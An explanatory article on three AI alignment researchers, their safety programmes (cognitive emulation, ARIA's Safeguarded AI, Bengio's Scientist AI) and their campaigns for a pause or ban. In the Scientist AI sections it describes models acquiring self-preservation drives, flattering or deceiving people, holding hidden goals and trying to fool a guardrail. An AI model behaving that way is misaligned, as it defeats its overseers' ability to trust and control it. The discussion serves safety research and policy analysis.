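# Alignment researchers who lead technical programmes and campaign on AI policy

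## Three researchers, their programmes and their public roles

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and also the research on that problem. The alignment researchers Connor Leahy, Yoshua Bengio and David "davidad" Dalrymple each led a programme to build a safer kind of AI while speaking publicly about where the technology was heading. Leahy and Bengio also asked governments to stop part of its development.

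When the head of a research programme argues for laws, the programme could gain attention, money or followers, and the researcher could lose standing as a neutral expert. If both happen, somebody has to weigh the gain against the loss. A legislator who hears that an AI system may escape human control will want to know whether the speaker is reporting a finding or arguing a case. The researcher may think it strange to warn of a danger without saying what should be done about it.

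### Terms

A technical agenda is a research programme with a stated goal, a method, and a reason to think the method would make AI safer. Advocacy is public speech or work that aims to bring about a particular policy. A researcher who says AI is dangerous but does not support a particular policy is giving a warning, which is weaker than advocacy because people who want opposite laws can agree with it.

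Perceived neutrality is an audience's belief that an expert's factual claims do not depend on the policy he wants. The audience can be wrong in either direction, because one researcher may campaign hard and still report his results honestly, while another may never mention a law but slant every result towards the one he wants. Whether campaigning makes an audience trust a researcher less is therefore a separate question from whether it biases his research.

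Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, similarly describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such a system, though several AI companies have named it as their goal.

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to stop together, and outsiders had to be able to verify that they had. If the laboratories did not do this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also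 said that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general.

A ban on superintelligence would leave other AI lawful. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. The ban therefore has no set duration, unlike the proposed pause, which had a minimum length in months. ControlAI, a nonprofit, campaigns for a global prohibition on superintelligence but does not support moratoriums on AI data centres, which it says fail to deal with the risk of extinction.

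### Three careers

Connor Leahy is a German-American researcher and entrepreneur. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he reverse-engineered the language model GPT-2 in his student room in 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a grassroots community that set out to replicate GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, as open-source software. Its GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, was then the largest open-source model of its type in the world. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022 to work on what they call the control problem. Its agenda was cognitive emulation, a proposal for bounded AI systems that reason in steps a human can follow. Leahy was chief executive until 2026. In March of that year he announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that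 he was joining ControlAI as US director. His ControlAI staff biography, *Connor Leahy*, describes him as now focused on policy and reports that he has briefed the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, among others.

Yoshua Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and his website describes him as the most-cited living scientist in any field. He was famous long before he began campaigning publicly. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said he signed the 2023 pause letter because the technology had accelerated unexpectedly, and added, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". In August 2024 he became scientific director of Dalrymple's programme,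 as ARIA (2024) announced; the two had already written a position paper together. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He is LawZero's co-president and scientific director. He was Mila's scientific director when he signed the pause letter and is now its scientific advisor.

David Dalrymple is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before he joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. There he launched Safeguarded AI, a programme to obtain mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. In ARIA's introduction to the programme, Dalrymple argued that "when stakes are high, promising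 test results aren't enough". ARIA appoints its programme directors for fixed terms, typically three years with a possible extension of two. Dalrymple still held the post in late November 2025. By 30 April 2026, when the agency published *Term-limited by design*, he had handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge and stayed on as technical advisor.

Accounts differ on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI or only advised it. ControlAI's own pages favour the second version. Its page *Andrea Miotti* names Miotti as founder and chief executive, while its biography of Leahy credits him with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture but not ControlAI. According to Wikipedia, he advised ControlAI before joining its staff. The confusion may come from ControlAI's close ties to Conjecture, where in 2023 Leahy was chief executive and Miotti was head of strategy.

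### Four kinds of public speech

"Speaking out on AI" can mean giving a general warning, supporting a stated policy, helping to draft a law, or chairing an official assessment of the evidence. These activities call for very different responses from an audience. Most of the dated examples of general warnings and policy support come from three public letters.

| Letter | What the signatories asked for | Bengio | Leahy | Dalrymple |
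|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk, with no policy named | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is the clearest example of a general warning. The single-sentence statement from the American research nonprofit calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, but does not say what anyone should do about it. This probably helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside some of their sharpest critics. Leahy's comments on the day of its release were similarly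 general. He told reporters that the people who actually work on the technology take the threat seriously, according to ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

The Center for AI Safety sorted most of the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Bengio comes second on the list, as an AI scientist. Leahy comes much further down, among the other notable figures, who also include members of parliament and a musician. That label is crude (Sam Altman of OpenAI has it too), but the two men did start with different credentials. An audience that trusts Leahy less than Bengio may be responding to that difference rather than to Leahy's campaigning.

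Dalrymple's public statements can be classed as warnings. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with him from 28 November 2025, attributes the programme's change of course to faster-than-expected progress in the most advanced AI. This warning is mild and includes no request to governments. Neither the interview nor his work alongside people who support a pause or a ban shows that he supports one himself.

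By signing the pause letter, Leahy and Bengio supported a stated policy. Fortune (2023) named both among more than 1,100 early signatories, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March 2023. The six-month halt drew the headlines, but the signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, official tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Leahy was running an AI safety company when he signed, so he was asking governments to spend more on his own field. The request may have been sound, but a sceptical listener could still notice his interest in it, and this is a common way for experts to come to look less neutral.

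The AI companies did not stop, and by the autumn of 2025 the demand had changed from a pause to a ban. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) dates the superintelligence statement to 22 October 2025 and lists supporters ranging from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, the former aide to Donald Trump. Bengio was among the first to sign, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* and the organiser's press release. He had launched LawZero a few months earlier.

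Leahy's signature on the 2025 statement is unconfirmed, but his position is clear. Around the first international AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, he was working with ControlAI to persuade governments to pause the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area. As ControlAI's US director, he now leads an American campaign for the prohibition the statement calls for. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages urging their representatives to support legislation for a ban. Some of that work took place before Leahy became US director.

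Helping to draft a law goes further than supporting a policy. A drafter has to decide what the law forbids, who enforces it and what the penalties are, which a signatory can leave to others. There is no confirmed case of Leahy, Bengio or Dalrymple helping to draft a law. ControlAI's account of its American work describes briefings and messages from constituents but mentions no drafting. Leahy has testified before the Canadian House of Commons, but a witness who tells legislators what he wants is still only supporting a policy.

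Only Bengio has chaired an official assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which he still chairs and which reviews AI capabilities, risks and safeguards. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the 2026 edition. This kind of speech is not advocacy, and it depends more on perceived neutrality than the other three kinds do, because governments that disagree about policy have to be able to accept the same account of the facts.

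### Unequal cases

In late 2026 Bengio was the only one of the three who held both roles in full, directing research at LawZero while campaigning. His website shows how closely the two roles are now linked. It lists a formal argument that a Scientist AI predictor could describe agents and their actions honestly without becoming an agent itself, a speech to the UN Security Council, and an opinion article inviting employees of the leading AI companies to ask whether their work makes anyone safer. The article's headline is a call for those who put safety first to leave. In another article, for *TIME*, he calls for stronger regulatory oversight and for new training methods that make AI safe by design, which LawZero exists to develop. Critics will therefore see him as recommending his own organisation's work, though admirers will see a scientist explaining a danger and its remedy.

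Leahy led technical research and campaigned on AI policy for about three years, from the pause letter of March 2023 to his departure from Conjecture in March 2026. He is now a campaigner and former researcher. Dalrymple ran a publicly funded programme over nearly the same period, but there is no confirmed case of him calling for a particular law.

These differences limit what a comparison can establish. Dalrymple's programme is a useful contrast because it had £59 million without a public campaign by its director, but that money came from the government, and private companies and nonprofits have to raise funds in other ways. Bengio had won the Turing Award years before he signed the pause letter, so reporters and ministers would probably have listened to him about LawZero even if he had never asked for a ban.

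## What each programme set out to build, and what it needs from governments

Leahy, Dalrymple and Bengio each proposed AI whose safety would come from its design. AI companies usually train a system first, then test it, correct the bad behaviour they find, and release it without knowing what the tests missed. All three researchers thought this was the wrong way to build a powerful system.

The programmes' designs have little in common technically, but none would protect the people who adopt it if a rival company ignored the safer method and built a dangerous system. They would be in as much danger as everyone else. Each programme therefore needs cooperation from outside developers, and it may take a government to compel it.

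### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture proposed bounded systems, whose builders would know in advance what the systems can and cannot do. These systems would also use human-followable reasoning, reaching their answers through steps that a person could read and check.

Suppose a bank wants an AI system to review loan applications. An ordinary language model can give a verdict and a plausible explanation, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the verdict. A cognitive emulation would do the review as a series of small tasks, such as reading the applicant's income and comparing it with the repayments, and record the result of each. An auditor could inspect these results and, if the verdict was wrong, find the step that caused the error.

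By December 2024 Conjecture was calling its goal "cognitive software". In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) use the term for programs that do work a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper, but that conventional code cannot do. They want engineers to develop, test and maintain these programs like any other software, and to stop treating AI as a brain in a box that users must coax into cooperating.

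Leahy and Alfour begin their case against current AI with a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database. Nobody fully understands its millions of lines of code, so after changing a single line, engineers have to run millions of tests, and thousands fail. Leahy and Alfour think neural networks are worse because Oracle's engineers can test one piece of the database by itself, while an AI developer has no readable code to divide into pieces. The developer can only measure how the whole network behaves on chosen questions, and correcting one failure often causes another that nobody predicted.

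Leahy and Alfour's most important claim for policy is that AI developers can make a network more capable by adding data and chips, without understanding it any better. They contrast this with most engineering, where a lack of understanding eventually stops progress. A software company that does not understand its own code, for example, reaches a point where it can no longer add features or fix faults, which they call "software senescence". If they are right that AI developers escape this limit, a company that pursues cognitive emulation will be at a competitive disadvantage, because it has to understand each step while its rivals can progress just by buying more chips.

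Leahy and Alfour also argue in the roadmap that readable software would make liability laws easier to enforce. If a programmer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made members of an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. A ranking system that learned from data could have the same effect without any such line, and the company could blame the algorithm. They mention SB 1047, a Californian bill that by their account would have made developers liable when AI caused more than $500 million of damage, and they blame technology companies for its defeat.

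The main objection to cognitive emulation is that Conjecture published too little detail for outsiders to judge it. The roadmap is long, but an outsider would also want a precise test of whether a system is bounded, a working system to try it on, and results comparing that system with an ordinary model on the same tasks. There is no confirmed public demonstration of this kind.

There is also a technical reason to want one. If a language model carries out each small task, every step still contains a network that nobody understands, and the readable record covers only what passed between the steps. Breaking up the work probably limits the damage any one step can do. But to guarantee a limit on the damage the whole system can do, its builders would also have to show that the steps cannot combine into something harmful.

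Leahy and Alfour answer doubts about feasibility by pointing to other industries. Engineers learned to predict how bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors would behave before building them, usually by studying something small first. This history is encouraging, but it does not show that anyone can do the same for machines that reason. With Conjecture coming to an end, that evidence may never be produced. Leahy and Alfour could still be right about what is wrong with current AI, even if their remedy does not work.

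Some customers might want cognitive emulation even if competitors ignored it, particularly those who have to explain their decisions to a court or a regulator. But the roadmap opens with its main concern, that AI on its current path will become able to replace all of humanity and that people are unlikely to survive this. Cognitive emulation cannot prevent that while other companies continue on the current path, which fits Leahy's argument that safe superintelligence requires a ban.

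### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple's programme belongs to a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. The position paper that he wrote with Bengio and others, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), requires a system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's surroundings behave, including how they respond to what the system does.
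- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will.

One use ARIA has in mind is balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model would describe the generators, power lines and customer demand. The specification might cap the yearly chance of the grid's frequency leaving its safe range at some small number. The verifier would then check the AI controller against the model and either certify it or refuse. A valid proof covers every situation the model allows, including those nobody thought to test.

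Such a proof is hard to find when the controller is a neural network. The second programme thesis, which ARIA published in May 2026, relies on certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system has the desired property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If it always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. Finding a certificate can take an enormous search, but checking one takes little computation. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the searching, because a small, trusted program will reject any certificate that is wrong.

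#### The gatekeeper plan

The original thesis, from early 2024, had both a technical and a political aim. ARIA planned to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, which would sit between an AI agent and the world and let the agent act only within verified limits.

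The plan was to persuade by example: companies and governments would see that the method worked and was profitable, and would then agree to require it. The plan proposed no law, and developers would not have had to use a gatekeeper at first. For it to succeed, the demonstration had to be ready before AI became too powerful for anyone to wait for it.

In November 2025 the programme was close to selecting a team to develop specialised AI that could use its mathematical tools. Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably select nobody. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, Dalrymple quickly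 agreed.

The second thesis, by his successor Nora Ammann, described what would replace it. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to the programme's toolkit. The toolkit includes languages for describing systems that mix software with physical processes and chance, a store in which many AI agents can build and check proofs at once, and ways for people to inspect the results. Ammann also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand AI risks, starting with cybersecurity.

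Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall, which has a mathematical proof that its software meets its specification. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires and now send data over the internet, where AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. He pointed out that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure.

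ARIA presents the change as an increase in ambition, which is fair for the toolkit, but the new goal is less ambitious about controlling AI itself. A gatekeeper would have restrained the most powerful agents directly, whereas a verified firewall protects one target from whatever those agents do. The funding shifted because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, but the goal changed partly because the agreement he had hoped for seemed unlikely to come in time. Of the three agendas, this is the clearest case of a technical plan being scaled back when the policy it depended on was not adopted.

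#### Guarantees about the physical world

The main objection to formal guarantees is that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and the model may leave out something important. If the engineers who model a power grid omit a rare transformer fault, the grid can still fail even though the proof is valid. Engineers can list most of what matters for a single machine. Guarantees are hardest to obtain for general-purpose agents that deal with people, the systems people most want to restrain, because the list of what matters has no obvious end. A specification such as "cause no serious harm" would need a model of human biology, the economy and much else.

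*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. Where the modellers are unsure, they should allow for more possibilities than they expect, because a controller that is safe in every storm the model allows will be safe in the milder storms that actually come. They may also use several models at once, so that the guarantee does not depend on a single guess. ARIA adds monitoring during use, which warns the operators when something happens that the model does not allow.

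That answer seems good for a power grid but weaker for a general agent. If the modellers allow for every way people might react to an AI system's advice, almost any advice could lead to harm in some cases, and the verifier would approve very little. The objection is weakest for software, because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than they can describe a city. The move towards firewalls therefore suits the method, although Dalrymple gave other reasons for the move, including the need to make an impact sooner.

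The new programme still needs regulators who are willing to accept a company's proof as part of its safety case and can tell whether the proof concerns the system actually in use. As Ammann points out in a thesis for ARIA, a proof has little value unless other organisations will rely on it. Without such regulators, verification is still good engineering, but only careful companies will buy it.

### Scientist AI

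Bengio's agenda starts from the claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to escape human control (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Affordances are the actions available to a system, and goal-directedness means that it prefers some outcomes to others and acts accordingly. Removing any one of the three should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only report probabilities.

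The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a doctor asked whether a drug damages the liver, the system would weight several explanations of the evidence by how well each fitted the data and how simple it was. It would then give a probability, which would not be close to zero or one if the evidence was poor. The term "world model" means something different in Safeguarded AI, where people and AI tools write an explicit model for a verifier to use, whereas a Scientist AI would learn its theories from data.

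The planned system would help human scientists and study whether anyone could build superintelligence safely. It would also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

#### The 2026 safety argument

The 2025 paper deliberately avoided equations. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues presented a formal mathematical argument about the part of the system that makes predictions, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to avoid what they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and might not be able to detect from the system's answers. They think current training methods encourage it in two ways. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded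 for pleasing people may learn to flatter or deceive them.

Their first remedy is to change the training data. If a website says that a vaccine causes a certain illness, an ordinary language model learns to produce more text like it. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a particular author made the claim on a particular date, which is true whether or not the vaccine is harmful. The predictor has to treat whether the vaccine causes the illness as a separate, unknown fact and estimate its probability. Either a real side effect or a rumour could explain the website's claim, but the explanation also has to fit clinical trials and everything else in the data.

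"Someone claimed X" and "X is true" are therefore different statements with different probabilities. The designers use the factual form only for direct measurements, proofs, completed computations and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. They hope the predictor will learn to explain why people say things, including selfish and threatening things, without copying their motives.

Their second remedy is consequence invariance, which means developers must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happens after people read its predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank. If developers rewarded an AI system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they describe. Under Bengio's design, developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and cannot use its later success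 even to choose between two saved versions. They may add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and nothing in the starting assumptions distinguishes them, swapping their labels must also swap the predictor's answers. The paper gives the example of a number that moves randomly left or right, where the published prediction influences the direction. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number to a chosen place on the right, because any pull towards that place must come with an equal pull towards its mirror image on the left. The authors acknowledge that the predictor could still pull the number towards the centre, since the centre is its own mirror image.

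The guardrail comes last. Ordinary computer code, which people can audit, surrounds the predictor and decides whether to release each answer. For a harm H that the designers have chosen, the code compares two of the predictor's own estimates:

increase in risk = logit(probability of H if the answer is released) − logit(probability of H if it is withheld)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When p is small, raising the logit by 0.1 makes the harm about 10 per cent more likely. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the code withholds the answer. The system as a whole therefore takes consequences into account, but it does so in code, where people can see the rule.

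#### What the theorem proves

The guardrail has an obvious problem, which is that it relies on the predictor to report the danger of the predictor's own answers. A bad predictor could underestimate the harm and let itself through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it raises the risk of H by more than an acceptable total. Their theorem limits the chance that training will produce one:

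probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, imagine sorting randomly initialised predictors, before any training, into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion was dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion. (These numbers are invented.)

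The authors expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot lets it gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments each, which takes 10,000 separate misjudgements. If one predictor in a hundred made any given misjudgement and the misjudgements were independent, only 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000 predictors would make them all. The authors say this figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence.

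The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost immediately from the assumptions about C and R. The argument therefore depends on whether those assumptions hold. The paper gives reasons to think R is small, but does not establish this for any specific danger. It argues that C is small because consequence-invariant training gives the predictor no direct push towards causing harm, though an accidental push remains possible. The data and the starting assumptions must also be neutral. Even a perfectly honest predictor must keep the total risk within the acceptable limit when it works behind the guardrail, and somebody has to check this for each use.

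In practice nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove the claim about R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but a search that found none would not prove it.

The theorem also does not cover people who misuse the predictor, mistakes caused by a lack of data, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. When LawZero (2026) announced the paper, it stated most of these limits and described the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. In the same announcement, Iulian Serban, LawZero's research director, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem does not show this, because another AI system might try to fool the guardrail, and the paper leaves hostile inputs for future work.

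#### Whether it would work, and in time

Much of the design does not yet exist. The process that turns ordinary text into "someone claimed X" records is only a list of requirements, and nobody has shown that a predictor trained this way would match ordinary language models. The exact calculation the design aims at is far too large for any computer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can approximate it, leave a wide safety margin and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. They add that imperfect estimates would not lead a predictor to steer the world. They also propose experiments to check, for example, that the system answers consistently when the same claim is put in its factual and its "someone claimed" form, or in different languages.

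A harder objection is that a network might contain information, or even a goal, that never appears in its output. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The authors propose making the system write out each step of its reasoning in plain language, with a probability for each. A hidden goal would then have to either appear in those steps or cause a long series of coordinated errors, and the authors argue that such a series is very unlikely. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution.

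The second half of the answer depends on the least certain part of the theorem. Random errors rarely line up, but a hidden goal would make them line up. A defender of the theorem can say that training does not reward such goals, but a critic can reply that training for accurate prediction might favour networks that plan, and that these networks might acquire goals more often. The dispute is about the size of C, and no experiment has settled it.

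Scientist AI could also work but arrive too late, since companies are already building agents. Bengio and colleagues come closest to answering this concern with a strategy they set out in 2025, called "anytime preparedness". Researchers would fine-tune an existing language model as a short-term guardrail while working towards the long-term goal of training a Scientist AI from scratch, so that they always have the best protection available so far.

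The plan is sensible, but the early version would lack what makes Scientist AI distinctive. It would start from a model that imitates people, and the authors warn that such models may have human-like drives. Safeguarded AI gives another reason to worry about time, since progress in general-purpose AI overtook part of Dalrymple's plan in less than two years. But faster progress can also help a safety programme, as it did here by saving ARIA from paying for some of the work.

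Bengio and his co-authors designed the guardrail partly because they thought competitors might ignore them and build powerful agents despite the risks. But a company has to choose to install a guardrail, and it may see each blocked action as a lost sale. Bengio and his co-authors also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so its makers would have to keep up with the richest companies in the industry.

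They write that preventing misuse, and stopping people from turning a Scientist AI into an agent, will require laws, regulation and international treaties as well as technology. They see global coordination as the only solution to the race between companies and between countries. They hope safe AI would make coordination easier, because governments could then restrict dangerous systems without giving up most of the benefits. These policies would also give the researchers time to finish their work.

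### Choosing how much risk to accept

Someone has to set the probability of harm above which a guardrail blocks an action, and even a low threshold can allow more harm than it seems to.

Here is an illustrative example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A guardrail permits any action whose chance of causing serious harm is at most one in a million. An AI system takes ten million actions a year. If every action were right at the limit, the expected number of serious harms would be:

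10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a year

If the guardrail's estimates are accurate, the rule permits at most ten harms a year on average. The real figure could be far lower, because many actions would be much safer than the rule requires. If the guardrail underestimated every risk by a factor of ten, the limit would be 100 harms a year. The harms could also be spread unevenly, because one mistaken assumption could affect thousands of actions at once. The system might then cause no harm for nine years and a hundred harms in the tenth, which still averages ten a year.

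Engineers can measure how accurate the estimates are and work out how many useful actions the guardrail would block at each threshold. Tightening the limit to one in a billion would reduce the expected harms to at most one every hundred years, but it might block so many actions that a hospital or a power company could not use the system.

Researchers cannot measure whether ten harms a year is acceptable. That depends on what counts as serious harm, who suffers it, who benefits, and what would happen without the AI system. People might accept ten injuries a year from a system that prevents hundreds, but refuse to accept even one epidemic. A company that sets the threshold on its own also sets it for people who had no say and may gain nothing from its product.

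A single company cannot see the whole risk either. If ten companies each ran a system like the one in the example, the same threshold would permit up to 100 expected harms a year, even though each company could truthfully report a limit of ten. Somebody has to look at the total and divide it among the companies, which is a normal job for a regulator.

Both research programmes accept much of this. Bengio and colleagues say that people must decide what counts as harm and how much total risk is acceptable, and they warn that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable result. They mention, as one option, a risk budget that the system uses up as it releases answers. ARIA says that safety specifications contain choices about acceptable risk, and it has sought proposals for how the people affected could deliberate over them. A proof can show that a system stays within a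 limit, but two developers could each correctly prove that they meet very different limits.

A researcher who builds a guardrail therefore faces a policy question. He can ask a public body to set the threshold, or he can recommend a number himself. Neither choice requires him to campaign for a pause or a ban, which concerns the much larger question of whether companies should build the most dangerous systems at all.

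### What each agenda keeps without government action

The agendas differ in how much they lose if governments do nothing. Cognitive emulation would lose most of its value as a protection against superintelligence, because its proponents expect less cautious developers to move faster. Safeguarded AI has already given up its most demanding political goal and can still produce useful tools. Scientist AI falls in between. It could help scientists and any company that chose to use its guardrail, but the companies that most needed restraining might be the least willing to install it.

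| Agenda | Technical claim | Policy it depends on | What remains without that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Bounded systems that reason in readable steps are easier to test, control and hold someone responsible for | Limits on AI that is more powerful than its developers can understand, including a ban on superintelligence | Traceable software for customers who want it, and a critique of current AI development |
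| Safeguarded AI, original plan | A gatekeeper can keep a powerful agent within mathematically verified limits | International agreement that powerful AI must work through gatekeepers | Demonstrations in particular industries, with no hold over other developers |
| Safeguarded AI since the pivot | AI can help people produce formally verified software and control systems much faster | Regulators who accept proofs as evidence, and a public process for setting specifications | Open-source tools and better-protected infrastructure |
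| Scientist AI | A predictor trained without regard to the consequences of its answers is very unlikely to develop harmful hidden goals, if the stated assumptions hold | Rules that make developers use trustworthy guardrails, public risk limits, and international coordination to slow the race | A research tool, and a guardrail for companies that volunteer to use it |

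## The case that research and campaigning belong together

If a technical programme needs something from governments, the people who run it have an obvious reason to ask for it. Some defenders of combining research and campaigning go further and say that researchers ought to speak out. They argue that experts owe the public their real opinions, that nobody can do the research safely until governments stop the race, and that people who built the technology or understand its dangers should act on what they know.

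### Candour

While running Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour discussed a pause with many researchers, investors and politicians. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they complained that too many of these people thought stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be wonderful but was infeasible. These people reasoned that experts who demanded a stop would sound extreme and be taken less seriously when they asked for something modest. They concluded that experts should argue for the modest measure and keep quiet about the rest, without saying anything false.

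Leahy and Alfour call this lying, whatever the motive, because hiding a belief in this way predictably misleads other people. They also think it is a bad strategy. Experts who soften their views often blame the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as respectable. Leahy and Alfour wrote that anyone who feels stuck in the window should realise that "YOU ARE the Overton window", since that range depends partly on what experts are willing to say.

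Suppose a minister consults ten experts who would all privately prefer to halt AGI development. Nine recommend voluntary safety policies because they think they can't openly call for a halt. The minister will reasonably conclude that the tenth, who does call for one, is a crank. Leahy and Alfour said something similar had happened to them. Many safety experts had publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. People then told Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used his company's policy to present a moratorium as an extreme position.

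They want experts to be honest even when honesty seems to raise the chance of catastrophe, because political manoeuvring has more side effects than people expect. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* (2026) adds that there are dozens of Overton windows, used by different people, so a speaker who is less than candid about his views cannot know which of them he is moving.

Some readers replied that this is not what most people mean by lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and he deceives nobody unless he hides his preference for $20. They are right about the word, and right that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. But the minister still needs to know that the other nine would prefer a halt. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up to the essay, makes the broad definition explicit by counting omissions, misdirection and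 even accidents as lies if they predictably leave listeners more wrong about the world or what the speaker thinks. It accepts that some lies are justified.

Leahy and Alfour may also have mistaken disagreement for silence. They accused Paul Christiano, a researcher associated with responsible scaling policies, of "the loudest silence". On the same day, Christiano published his view that a long, well-enforced global pause could significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it. But he thought the world was not united, and that a pause in the West alone might push AI development into countries with laxer rules. He wanted governments to require safeguards that would often cause temporary pauses. Leahy and Alfour were right that he saw merit in a pause, but he had reasons other than looking respectable for not campaigning for one.

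Their complaint fits Sam Altman better. One reader of the essay recalled Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. A senator quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

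#### Speaking out from inside an AI company

Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, applied the argument to people who join AI companies to make them safer but privately prefer a ban. They accepted that these employees could stay and keep making the race slightly less dangerous ("plan B"), provided the employees said publicly that an agreement to stop the race ("plan A") would be better. They pointed out that although the United States did not reduce its nuclear arsenal unilaterally, people still made clear they would support a deal.

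Their reasoning uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs the others to catch a stag, so he will hunt the stag only if he expects them to join him. Hunters who all prefer the stag may therefore still settle for rabbits. When researchers say publicly that they would support an agreement, each has more reason to expect that the others would too.

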